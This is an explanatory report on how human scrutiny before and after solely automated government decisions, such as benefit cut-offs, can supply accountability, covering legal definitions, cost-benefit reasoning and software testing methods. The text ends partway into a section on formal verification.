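# Human Scrutiny Before and After Automated Decisions Made With No Human Present

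## What it means to decide with no human present

An automated decision is a decision about a particular case that takes effect without a person reviewing and approving it. Public agencies have made such decisions for decades, mostly in routine, high-volume work such as taxes, traffic fines and family benefits. Computers settle about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns submitted in the Netherlands each year, according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), and in 2014 they settled 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit cases. Officials handle the rest, usually because a fraud rule has flagged the case or because the family has ties abroad and the database lacks the facts. Banks and employers automate decisions about credit limits and job applications in much the same way.

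The usual worry about automated decisions made with no human present is that nobody scrutinized them. One remedy is to put a person back at the point of decision, the moment when the outcome of a particular case becomes fixed. Another is to have accountable people examine the decision process before anyone uses it on real cases, and keep enough evidence to check afterwards whether a given decision was just. Comparing these remedies requires defining some terms, because lawyers, officials and computer scientists use the same words for different things.

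### Automated decisions and machine recommendations

If software recommends refusing a loan, and an employee reads the file, weighs the recommendation and is free to lend anyway, the employee makes the decision. If the refusal letter is sent automatically, the decision is automated. Statutes often call such decisions "solely automated". Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated when "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

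Human involvement is "meaningful" here when a person with the authority, information and time to change the outcome takes part in the decision. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out a similar test in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) under the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Under the ICO's test, the person must take part in every case, before the decision reaches the individual. Occasional spot checks therefore fail, because nobody looks at the cases outside the sample. Designing or building the system does not count either, because the designer works long before any particular outcome is at stake. In the ICO's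 example of a decision that passes, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and the HR manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning.

In practice, the line between automated and human decisions is blurry. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers scrutinized applicants rated higher-risk more closely. When campaigners challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it only allocated applications and did not decide them. Palmiotto (2024) uses the case in *When Is a Decision Automated?* to argue that legal definitions miss most of what happens, since software usually takes over parts of a decision and leaves the final approval to a person. Officials may also rely on a recommendation so heavily that their approval adds nothing. *Human Oversight of Automated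 Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

Organisations do not always know whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a lawyers' briefing, says the employers did not realise they were doing so. A single procedure can also include both solely automated decisions and decisions involving a person. Palmiotto notes that Norway's immigration directorate automated the approval of family residence and citizenship applications, while a caseworker assesses every application the software does not approve.

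Writers also disagree about how much the term "automated decision" should cover. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) includes any process in which software supplies information that a human later relies on, which is broader than the definition used here. The ICO's reading is narrower. It holds that a business that chooses which payment cards to accept has made the decision itself, and that the machine that rejects a card only applies it. That reasoning has some merit, but it might exclude many simple benefit rules, and someone whose payment stops is no better off because the software only compared two numbers. This report therefore also counts decisions in which software only applies a simple rule.

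### Where a person can stand

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name three arrangements: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. A human in the loop approves each case. A human on the loop watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong. A human in command sets the rules, decides what the system is for and reviews its results, but does not handle individual cases as they go through. Only approval of each case keeps a decision from being automated in the sense above, because a decision that is merely supervised still takes effect unless the supervisor intervenes.

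In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) offer a more precise way to tell whether a human can influence an automated decision. They model the procedure as a computation that sometimes pauses to query a human. A query is "real" only if different answers can lead to different final outputs, and pressing the stop button does not count as an answer. If the human can stop the process but no query is real, the researchers call this trivial monitoring. Their example is a driver whose route planner offers one route to take or leave. A driver who picks among several routes has real influence, but only at the end. The driver is involved throughout if the planner keeps asking questions, such as when they are leaving and what they are bringing, and may end up suggesting the train.

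In some settings, the stop button matters more than the word "trivial" suggests. A supervisor who halts a run of benefit cut-offs keeps people paid, although halting a run of new applications leaves everybody waiting. The EDPS considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind because it is the last chance to intervene before an output takes effect. Evidence is needed to establish how well people use that chance.

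### The people behind an unattended decision

A decision made with no human present still depends on decisions people made earlier. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the computerisation of the Dutch student grants office. In the early years its staff were street-level bureaucrats, officials who deal directly with the public and have wide discretion. They knew many of their applicants. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. A girl might get less than a boy, on the theory that she could sew her own clothes. From the mid-1960s the office automated its work in stages, beginning with storing information and printing decisions. To automate each part, it had to standardise something officials had previously judged case by case.

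Discretion moved to the people who translate legislation into software. Zouridis and colleagues call them the new street-level bureaucrats, "although they never see an individual case". Cobbe and colleagues describe where such choices are made. Managers define the problem and buy or commission the system, developers select data and test what they have built, someone puts the result into use, and perhaps someone audits it later. For a benefit decision, the choices that matter most are probably the rule, the data, the threshold at which the software acts, and how a person can complain.

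A different organisation makes some of these choices. When the Dutch tax office settles a person's return, it also sets their official income, which goes into a national database. Other agencies then use that figure for their means-tested schemes. The figure goes in automatically for an estimated 3.5 million people who pay wage tax but need not file a return. An official at the receiving agency may not know how the figure was determined.

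### Written rules and learned models

How people can check these decisions depends on the kind of software. A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance, such as stopping a payment if earnings for the month exceed the limit. A learned model gets its behaviour from patterns in past cases with known outcomes. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those outcomes reasonably well. For a new claimant, the model might estimate a 0.87 chance of undeclared income, and the agency might stop every payment that scores above 0.8.

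A lawyer can compare the condition in the written rule with the statute and work out by hand what should happen to any given claimant. Most learned models contain no such condition, so examiners have to run the model on many cases and count its mistakes, overall and for particular groups. This gives them error rates but much less information about why one claimant scored 0.87. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) points out that what holds for a large part of a population may not hold for an individual. Better engineering would not remove this difficulty, because a claimant can be an exception to a sound statistic.

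The distinction between written rules and learned models is not strict. Developers can learn a decision tree from data, and if the tree is small, a person can read all of it. The EDPS groups decision trees with rule-based systems as interpretable by design. But a rule-based system with thousands of interacting conditions may be too complex for anyone to follow. Many learned models feed into a written rule, such as the 0.8 threshold, which a person chose. Readable code also does not guarantee that the earnings figure belongs to the right person.

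### Scrutiny, review and accountability

Prior scrutiny (lawyers say ex ante) is human examination of the decision process before an organisation applies it to real cases. Later review (ex post) is human examination of decisions already made, singly or in bulk. Bovens and Zouridis use "ex ante legal review" in a different, older sense, for the former practice in Dutch municipal social services of having a lawyer check welfare workers' decisions in advance. That lawyer was present at the point of decision, whereas prior scrutiny happens before there are any cases to look at. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* similarly distinguishes human "involvement", which happens while the decision is being made, from human "intervention", which comes afterwards, when someone asks for a person to look again.

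Due diligence is the set of checks that a responsible body must carry out and be able to show it carried out. The phrase comes from commerce, where a careful buyer examines a business before paying for it. Here it covers checks before and after an automated decision, such as testing the software on old files and then sampling the letters it produces. An agency that tested its software thoroughly but kept no record cannot show diligence, even if the software is good.

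Accountability means that a named person or body must explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences or order a remedy. Cobbe and colleagues take this structure from Bovens, who calls the two parties the actor and the forum. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, adds that the parties need to agree on a standard for judging the account, and warns that accountability cannot supply that standard. It can establish that an agency kept to its principles, but not that the principles were good. Lechterman also cites a finding that the World Bank is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. A benefit agency could easily end up the same way, reporting punctually to its ministry while claimants cannot reach anyone by phone.

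### A benefit agency with 100,000 decisions

Suppose an agency pays a benefit to people whose monthly earnings stay under a limit. Each month, its software compares claimants with payroll data that employers have sent to the tax office. If the matched earnings exceed the limit, the software stops the benefit and sends a letter. No official looks at the case first. The agency makes 100,000 of these decisions a year, and 2 per cent of them (2,000) are wrong, meaning that the claimant was legally entitled to keep the benefit based on their true earnings.

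This system is nearly as simple as a rule-based system can be. People still made many choices in setting it up, and each one could have introduced an error.

| Step | What someone chose | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the law | Which income counts, and for which month | The coded condition departs from the statute |
| Threshold | Whether to act on any excess or only on a large or repeated one | One odd payday pushes a claimant over the limit |
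| Data source | To rely on payroll reports without asking the claimant | An employer reports late, twice or in the wrong amount |
| Matching | Which details must agree before a record counts as the claimant's | A stranger's wages attach to the claimant |
| Software | Who writes and tests it, and on which cases | A bug, or an update that changes a calculation |
| Notice | Whether to warn people first, how, and how long to wait | The warning goes to an old address and no correction arrives |
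| Complaint | Who hears objections, and whether payment continues meanwhile | A wrong decision stands because nobody hears of it |

The 2,000 could come from anywhere in the table, and their source affects how easy they are to find. If one payroll company's faulty file caused 1,500 of them, one person could find all 1,500 by examining that file, but if the 2,000 are unrelated errors, examining one helps little in finding the next. The figure also counts only people who lost a benefit they should have kept. Claimants who earned too much but whose wage records never reached the tax office are not among the 100,000.

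### Three questions about the same decision

People who dispute a decision like this often talk past each other, because they have different questions in mind.

1. Was the rule lawful and fair?
2. Did the agency apply the rule correctly, to facts that are true of this person?
3. Was the outcome just for this person?

The answers can differ. Suppose the statute counts wages in the month the claimant worked, but the software counts them in the month the employer paid. The software can then follow its rule correctly in every case and still stop payments that the law protects. In another case, the coded rule matches the statute but is applied to the wrong person's payroll record because the reference numbers are similar. In a third, the rule and the record are both correct, but the month's excess was back pay for a period when the employer had paid the claimant nothing and she had borrowed money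 for food. If the law counts back pay when it arrives, her case is not among the 2,000, but many people would still say that an official who knew her story should have left her benefit alone.

Legal traditions address the rule and its application more than an individual's complaint. Bovens and Zouridis describe legality in continental Europe as a requirement that official action rest on law, that the law set a standard for the content of that action, and that the administration apply that law. English judges reviewing a public body's decision generally ask whether the process was correct, not whether the outcome was right, as Cobbe and colleagues explain. There are exceptions, such as the principle of proportionality that Dutch officials must also observe.

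The woman's complaint concerns what Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls individual justice: the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to or generalisation from earlier ones. Binns distinguishes it from consistency and non-discrimination, and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. If that is right, prior scrutiny cannot settle whether an outcome was just for a particular claimant, because it ends before her case exists. But the human judgment can come after the decision. An official who hears her objection can also judge the case on its merits, though by then she may have gone several weeks without the money.

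## Why scrutiny should come before and after the decision: the argument

The claimant who lost a month's benefit over back pay can ask the agency why it has such a rule, and why it applied the rule to her. No official was there when the software stopped her payment, so the agency may have nobody who can answer. The case for scrutinising automated decisions both before and after they take effect rests on four claims:

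1. Anyone who exercises power over a person owes that person a justification.
2. A machine cannot answer for a decision.
3. If nobody takes part in the decision itself, somebody must have answered for the decision process before its first case.
4. Nobody can foresee every case, so somebody must also be able to test the results afterwards and put them right.

Few people reject the first claim outright. The dispute is mostly about whether scrutiny before and after a decision can substitute for having a person present when it is made.

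### What the agency owes the claimant

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) describe an explanation as an account of why a decision came out as it did, and a justification as an attempt to persuade someone that the decision was right. A justification therefore needs a norm and proof that the decision meets it. For example, "Your recorded earnings were over the limit" explains why an agency stopped a payment. To justify stopping it, the agency would have to show that the statute sets that limit, that back pay counts in the month it arrives, and that the payroll record belongs to the recipient.

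The distinction matters most for learned models. Even if nobody can explain why a claimant scored 0.87, the agency can show that it chose relevant data, measured the model's errors and had a lawful purpose. Malgieri and Pasquale think this kind of justification is more feasible than the alternatives, and they may be right. But it justifies the agency's use of the model, whereas the claimant wanted to know about her own payment.

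One reason the agency owes the claimant a chance to put her case is dignity. Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, suggests that the law acknowledges the value of people and their views by letting them put their case. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, cites an earlier judge's remark that a fair hearing helps to avoid a "sense of injustice". A more practical reason is that the claimant often knows something the agency does not, for instance that the wages belong to somebody else.

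### Rules that nobody adopted

American law has traditionally met this obligation in two ways. When an agency decides about one person based on facts specific to her, it gives her notice and a chance to be heard. When it makes a rule for everybody, there are too many people to hear, so it usually publishes a draft, invites comments and responds to them. The Supreme Court drew this line in two tax cases early in the twentieth century, holding that people had a right to be heard about a special tax based on their individual situations but not about an across-the-board one.

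In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) argues that automated systems make rules and decide individual cases at the same time, without following the procedure for either. Programmers change rules when they translate them into code, usually without meaning to. Colorado's benefits system applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, in breach of federal and state law. It also included a question for food stamp applicants about whether they were beggars. Citron requested the system's decision tables and the notes behind them but received no notes, so she could not tell whether a programmer or an official had thought of the question.

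Citron cites a federal appeals court which found that an agency had adopted a rule because it had followed a policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. By the same reasoning, code that misapplies a statute hundreds of thousands of times has also become a rule, whatever anybody intended. This argument seems more convincing for the beggar question, where somebody made a choice, than for a plain bug, which the agency should simply fix. Citron allows for this difference: she would reserve public consultation for interpretations that go beyond the existing rule, and rely on published code and testing to catch the rest.

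### Why a machine cannot answer

Suppose the letter that stopped the benefit came with a page of well-written reasons generated by the software. The claimant would have an explanation, possibly a good one, but there would still be nobody they could hold accountable for it.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson traces this difficulty to how law deters people. In *AI & Global Governance* (Bryson, 2018), she argues that legal deterrence works because people suffer when they lose status, liberty or property, and that nobody today can build a machine that these losses would deter in the same way. A legally responsible AI system would be "the ultimate shell company", shielding the people behind it from the consequences of what they do.

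Courts regularly hold companies liable even though companies, like automated systems, do not suffer. Bryson and Theodorou (2019) argue in *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* that this liability works only to the extent that real people stand to lose something when the company does wrong.

The argument relies heavily on deterrence, but its conclusion seems to hold even if accountability is mainly about learning from mistakes. Developers can retrain a model, but a person still has to decide that the old output was a mistake, order the change and compensate the claimant.

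### Answering for the process in advance

Bryson would make people answerable for software before it has decided anything. Organisations would log who wrote which code, when and why, and which software and data libraries they used. They would test the software before release, document the tests, and monitor it in use. If the software then did damage, the organisation would be liable unless it could prove it had done all this.

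Bryson argues that people can be held responsible for software even when it is too complex to understand. She points out that societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries without understanding the brains of the people who work in them. Accounts and logs are enough to establish who did what. According to InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency*, a report on one of her keynotes, she makes the same point about auditors, who can ask what the tests were and how the company knew its product was ready without studying each neuron of a neural network.

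Bryson and Theodorou offer driverless cars as evidence that automated decisions can be examined afterwards. After every fatal crash up to the time they wrote, newspapers could report within a week what the car had perceived and how it had classified it. But a crash is obvious, whereas a wrongly stopped benefit looks exactly like a rightly stopped one, so equally good records help the claimant less unless somebody checks them.

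Malgieri and Pasquale want scrutiny to begin before a system causes harm. Under their licensing scheme, a high-risk AI system would be unlawful until its provider had shown a public authority that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. The authority or provider would also publish the justification, or a summary of it, so that people could use it to contest decisions later. The scheme could begin with the largest companies, for example those whose systems affect more than a million people.

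Both proposals put the burden of proof on the organisation, but at different times, and the timing matters a great deal for a benefit agency. Liability makes the agency careful only if it expects somebody to sue, and most people who lose a few hundred pounds will not. Licensing does not depend on people suing, but it does need a regulator with enough staff and skill to refuse a licence. Malgieri and Pasquale themselves describe regulators as under-resourced, and hope that licence fees would help.

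### Why neither half is enough

Examiners can only test for situations they think of. Citron wants independent policy experts to write test cases, including unexpected ones, but accepts that no set of tests covers everything. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives a medical example of how a reasonable design can fail. Software that estimates a treatment's risk may assume that doctors can give a blood transfusion if something goes wrong. That assumption holds for nearly every patient, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who objects to transfusions.

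Some defects are also very hard to see in advance. Sales notes that bias in an opaque system may stay hidden until the system has made enough decisions for a pattern to show. So somebody has to look at real results, however good the preparation.

Later review has the opposite weakness, because it begins after the harm has happened. The agency can repay the missing month but cannot undo an eviction. Stopping a bad system late can also hurt people. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority prohibited Replika, a companion chatbot, and users who had grown attached to it suffered emotional distress. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but argue that a check before release would have avoided the dilemma.

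Later review also tends to follow complaints. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 people whose benefit the agency wrongly stopped file an appeal, and all of them win. The agency corrects those 200 decisions and leaves the other 1,800 standing, unless somebody asks whether the 200 have a common cause. The people who appeal are probably not typical either, since it helps to have time, an adviser and a letter that makes sense. Citron warns that poor notice discourages people from seeking a hearing, and that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right.

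Complaints may also draw attention to only one kind of mistake. If a terrorist gets past the US "No Fly" list and boards a plane, officials might well study the matching software and fix it. Citron thinks they probably would not if the software flagged a four-year-old. At the benefit agency, people who wrongly lose money may complain, but those who wrongly keep it have no reason to. If an agency corrects only the errors people report, its system can increasingly err in one direction.

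Prior scrutiny and later review also depend on each other. Colorado's system kept no audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so a hearing officer had little to examine. Somebody should have insisted on that record before the system went into use. What reviewers find in old decisions should become test cases for the next version of the software.

### Counting the cost

Scrutiny costs money, and American courts have a standard way of asking whether more procedure is worth it. It comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped without first holding a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution did not require one beforehand. Courts applying the test weigh three things:

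- what the person stands to lose;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interests, including the expense of the safeguard.

Judge Richard Posner reads the test as minimising the sum of two costs, that of wrong decisions and that of running the procedure. On this reading, an extra safeguard is worth having if

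N × r × h > F + N × c

where N is the number of decisions, r the reduction in the error rate, h the harm done by one wrong decision, F the safeguard's fixed cost and c its cost per case.

The benefit agency makes 100,000 decisions a year. A safeguard that cuts its error rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent prevents 1,000 wrong decisions a year. If each would have done harm worth 500 (an invented figure, in any currency), the safeguard saves 500,000 a year.

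| Safeguard (illustrative figures) | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off review of the process | 500,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Human check of every case, at 10 each | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | −500,000 |

The safeguard is worth 5 per decision (1 per cent of 500). A check that costs 10 per case therefore loses money however many cases there are, while the one-off review pays for itself after 40,000 decisions.

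Citron argues that courts are likely to get this wrong because they look at one case at a time. Hiring an expert to examine the software might cost 200,000 when the claimant has only 500 at stake, so the judge refuses. This approach made sense for hearings. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court declined to give nine suspended school students full evidentiary hearings, partly because schools would have had to pay for the same hearing in every later suspension. But once an expert finds a software error and a programmer fixes it, every later claimant benefits at almost no extra cost. Citron therefore wants courts to count the benefits across all the cases, discounting future ones to their present value.

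Her reasoning is sound for errors that share a cause, such as those caused by the faulty payroll file. If the errors are unrelated, a review may remove hardly any of them, making r close to zero. "One-off" reviews also usually have to be repeated, because software and laws change. If the agency had to repeat the review to keep the same gain, at most two reviews a year would be worthwhile at these figures.

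The result for human checks also depends on the assumptions. If a wrong decision caused more than 1,000 of harm, which is plausible for somebody who misses her rent, checking every case would be worthwhile. If 20,000 cases contained four-fifths of the errors that a full check would remove, the agency could check only those and prevent 400,000 of harm for 200,000. So the arithmetic mainly shows that a fixed cost becomes small per decision when an agency spreads it over many decisions, not that human checks are wasteful in general.

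Such a sum also leaves out a lot. An average harm of 500 could mean that 1,000 people each lose 500, or that ten people each lose 50,000 and 990 lose nothing, and most people would not think these equally bad. It also matters whether the errors fall mostly on one ethnic group. The agency does not know r until it has done the review. The sum gives no weight to being heard, which people may value even when it changes nothing. And a claimant with a legal right to her benefit does not lose that right because finding the mistake would cost more than the payment is worth.

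### What a person at the point of decision is for

Lawmakers often respond to worries about software by adding a person to each decision. Crootof and two other law professors call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers who fall into it assume that a person will supply whatever the machine lacks, but combining the two creates problems of its own. The professors take no side on whether humans or machines should decide. They complain that policymakers rarely say what they want the human to do, and they list nine possible roles.

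Their list also helps to work out what an agency loses if no human is present. For the benefit agency, the last column below covers whether someone could fill each role at another time.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Could it happen before or after the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, and adjust for circumstances | Yes for shared errors and bias; individual circumstances have to wait for an appeal |
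| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Only during operation, though without approving each case |
| Justificatory | Give reasons | Yes, if the agency has kept good records |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person | Disputed |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | Yes, if somebody with real authority approves the system |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something | Yes, but it achieves little at any time |
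| Friction | Slow things down | Partly; a compulsory waiting period also works |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | Yes, wherever there is work to do |
| Interface | Connect people with the system | Yes, for example on a helpline |

Most of these roles do not require an official to approve each case. The roles that are hard to fill without such approval are adjusting for individual circumstances when an appeal would come too late to prevent harm, and respecting people's dignity.

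### Is there a right to a human decision?

Some people hold that a person must make any serious decision about another person, however good the software. Crootof and colleagues separate two versions of this view. In the strong version, human involvement itself makes a decision more humane, and a machine decision reduces somebody to her "data shadow". In the weaker version, the human matters because she can listen, consider the context or change the outcome. Sales adds that models are often built on the assumption that past behaviour is the best guide to future behaviour, which neglects people's capacity to change.

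In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq opposes a general right of this kind. He considers arguments based on accuracy, people's interest in participating and receiving reasons, the need for individual treatment, and harm to others, and concludes that none justifies it. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which he thinks would usually deal better with concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the outcomes occur. For example, about 80 per cent of the claimants given a 0.8 chance of having undeclared income should turn out to have some.

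Human decisions can be bad. Crootof and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud. A later audit found that 93 per cent of the fully automated accusations were wrong, as were 44 per cent of those a human had reviewed. The reviewers seem to have helped a good deal, but a right to a decision of that quality is not worth much.

Huq's proposal fits well with prior scrutiny, because examiners can measure calibration on old cases and then again on new ones. But calibration describes a group. If the agency stops payments at a score of 0.8, about two in ten claimants with exactly that score have done nothing wrong, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. Those claimants need somebody to consider their own case, which is what Binns means by individual justice. A prompt human hearing after the decision would give them that, especially if payment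 continued in the meantime. It would also largely satisfy the weaker dignity argument, but not the strong one. Somebody who accepts the strong version should reject automated decisions about benefits altogether.

### Can an agency use its discretion in advance?

When a statute gives an official discretion, she is supposed to consider the case in front of her. English courts do not let public bodies "fetter" their discretion. A body may adopt a general policy, but may not refuse to listen to somebody who says her case is different. An agency whose software only applies the policy refuses to listen to anyone. Sales suggests that it may be unlawful to automate such decisions without oversight by the person who holds the power, and that software should perhaps only flag cases for her attention. Citron similarly takes a statute's statement that the decision maker "may" do something as a sign that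 agencies should not automate the decision.

The best reply is to concede most of this. An agency should ask whether a decision needs discretion before automating it, and leave it to officials if it does. Where discretion is needed only occasionally, as with many decisions, the agency could automate the ordinary cases and send anyone who claims special circumstances to an official before the payment stops. This might even improve on the old arrangement, since officials with wide discretion can be inconsistent, and Sales observes that English judges increasingly value consistent policies with room for exceptions.

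A legislature can also remove the discretion from the statute. That would deal with the legal problem but would not help the woman with back pay. The technology itself may create pressure to do this. Citron cites an account from Massachusetts in which IT specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. Examining the finished software would not reveal a policy that officials had dropped for this reason. Somebody would also have to examine the choice of rule while there was still time to change it.

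### Does anybody end up responsible?

If many people are each accountable for a small part of a process, perhaps nobody is accountable for the result. The policy team can blame the supplier, the supplier can blame the specification, and the manager who approved the system may have left.

A person at the point of decision does not necessarily solve this problem. There is always somebody to blame, but Crootof and colleagues show that she may be the wrong person. They borrow the terms "liability sponge", for somebody who takes the blame without having had real control, and "moral crumple zone", for somebody whose blame protects the system and those who built or bought it. Their examples include the US destroyer *John McCain*, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched an error-prone new navigation system to manual mode, not knowing that this removed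 safeguards, and the crew lost track of which station was steering. The navy charged him with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

According to InfoQ, Bryson thinks that liability belongs to the whole company rather than to individual programmers, and that the company can use contracts to recover its losses from suppliers. Sales reaches a similar position for government, where courts could treat a computer's decision as the decision of the authority that chose to use it.

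This gives the claimant somebody to sue, but it fits poorly with Bryson's own argument about deterrence. If machines cannot answer for decisions because they have nothing to lose, a public agency may not be able to either, since it pays compensation with taxpayers' money. Organisational liability probably needs a named official alongside it, and Sales notes proposals that every government decision, automated or not, should have one.

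That official could become a crumple zone too. To avoid this, she needs the authority to refuse to put the system into use, and enough information and time to judge it. The same conditions make human involvement meaningful in a single case, and there is little reason to require less when one person approves 100,000 decisions at once.

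## What testing can show before a system is allowed to decide

The official who approves the benefit agency's software becomes answerable for 100,000 decisions a year. She needs evidence that it will apply the law correctly. Her staff can gather it in seven steps:

1. Find the legal basis for every condition in the rule.
2. Turn the rule into a precise specification.
3. Compare the code with the specification.
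4. Test the software on past cases and invented ones.
5. Run it alongside officials without letting it affect anyone.
6. Compare its error rates between groups of people.
7. Decide when a case must go to a person, and when the whole system must stop.

A test can only compare software with a standard, so a mistake in the first two steps will survive all the others.

### From the statute to a specification

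The agency's lawyers can list each condition in the planned rule next to the provision that authorises it, and remove any condition that no provision authorises. This check would presumably have removed Colorado's question about whether food stamp applicants were beggars. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (*De-Risking Automated Decisions*, 2022) would first ask whether the organisation should automate the decision at all. They also warn that organisations have incentives to underestimate the risks, so somebody outside the project should probably check the answer.

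A specification states exactly what the software must do. It consists mainly of invariants, which are facts about a program that stay true whatever data it receives. The benefit agency might choose these:

- The software never stops a payment if the matched earnings are at or below the limit.
- It never stops a payment before the notice period has ended.
- If two claimants differ only in their earnings, the lower earner never loses a benefit that the higher earner keeps.

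Writing invariants exposes questions that the statute leaves open, such as which month back pay belongs to. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) points out that laws are often deliberately imprecise while code is exact, so people can always debate whether the two match. It is better for lawyers to have that debate before launch than for a programmer to settle it without noticing.

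Statutes also spread a rule across several paragraphs, so a programmer who stops reading early will write the wrong rule. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) works through the US tax rule on profits from selling a home. The first paragraph exempts the profit. Later ones cap the exemption at $250,000, raise the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and cancel the exemption for anyone who used it on another sale in the previous two years.

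French agencies divide this work between lawyers, who write a specification in ordinary language, and programmers, who often code from it without consulting the statute. Staff at one administration told Merigoux and colleagues that programmers spent hours on the phone asking lawyers what the specification meant. The researchers' programming language, Catala, puts each paragraph of the law beside its code, so a lawyer and a programmer can work through both together. The process is slow, with four two-hour sessions covering about 15 per cent of the section on home sales.

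### Reading the code and running it

Examiners can read code without running it (static analysis) or run it and check the results (dynamic testing). Reading can reveal mistakes in cases that nobody thought to test. Merigoux and colleagues wrote the French family benefit rules in Catala and found no difference between its results and those of the government's online simulator. When they then read the simulator's source code, they found that it ignored an exception to the income cap for families with one child in overseas territories.

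People who review code can also miss serious flaws. Heartbleed, a security flaw that threatened most internet users, came from a common programming error. The code was public and experts had reviewed it, but the flaw went unnoticed for two years. Kroll and colleagues recount that even commercial tools designed to find that class of error failed to detect it. They add that code alone does not show how a program will behave with different versions of the software it depends on.

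Relying on a lawyer's signature may be especially risky. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 law students Catala code with a deliberate bug, a reversed comparison that changed "at most" to "at least". After a short briefing and a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said. Two of those seven spotted the bug. The researchers found this very encouraging, since the students had never programmed and did not know American tax law, but an agency that relied on the other five would have put the faulty code into use.

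Running the software on old files shows how it handles ordinary cases. But those files contain few unusual cases, and the original decisions may have been wrong. So testers also invent cases where mistakes seem likely, such as earnings exactly at the limit, two paydays in one month, or twins with similar reference numbers. Someone then has to work out the right answer to each. In France, according to Merigoux and colleagues, tight budgets limit the number and quality of the cases lawyers write.

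Metamorphic testing compares a program's results for two nearly identical people, so testers don't have to work out the correct answer for every case. They may not know how much tax either person owes, but may still know which should owe more. Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, used this method on OpenTaxSolver, a free American program. They generated thousands of cases to check two limits on a tax credit for low-paid workers: married people filing separately could not claim it, and couples filing jointly could not claim it above a certain income. The 2018 and 2019 versions passed every test. The 2020 version failed most tests of the first limit and all tests of the second.

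This suggests that an agency should repeat its old tests after every update. It should not rely on metamorphic tests alone, because they miss errors that affect both people being compared equally. If a programmer set the benefit agency's earnings limit 100 too low, the lower earner would still do at least as well as the higher earner, so the test would pass.

Reading the code and running the program work better together. If the code shows that the program treats everyone below a limit identically, one test can cover them all.

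### Why no method works for every program

Testers cannot try everything. A rule that depends on only 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible combinations.

Testing also has a limit that faster computers would not remove. In the 1930s, the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually finish or run for ever. To see why, suppose somebody had written such a checker. They could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running for ever if the prediction is that it will finish, and finishing otherwise. The checker would therefore be wrong about at least that program.

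Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any that some programs have and others lack. For example, no general method can always tell whether a program will ever stop the benefit of somebody below the limit.

An agency needs to check only one program, not every possible program, and it can design that program to be easy to check. Kroll and colleagues draw this conclusion, and argue that observers can be certain a system has a property only if its designers built it to guarantee that property. Catala programs, for example, are easier to analyse because they contain no loops or recursion, which let a program repeat steps indefinitely. A rule about monthly earnings can be written without loops or recursion. Agencies with decades-old code may find checking much harder.

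### What a proof can establish

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer's help, that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The benefit agency could use this to prove that its software never stops a payment when matched earnings are at or below the limit, whereas tests could show this only for the cases tried.

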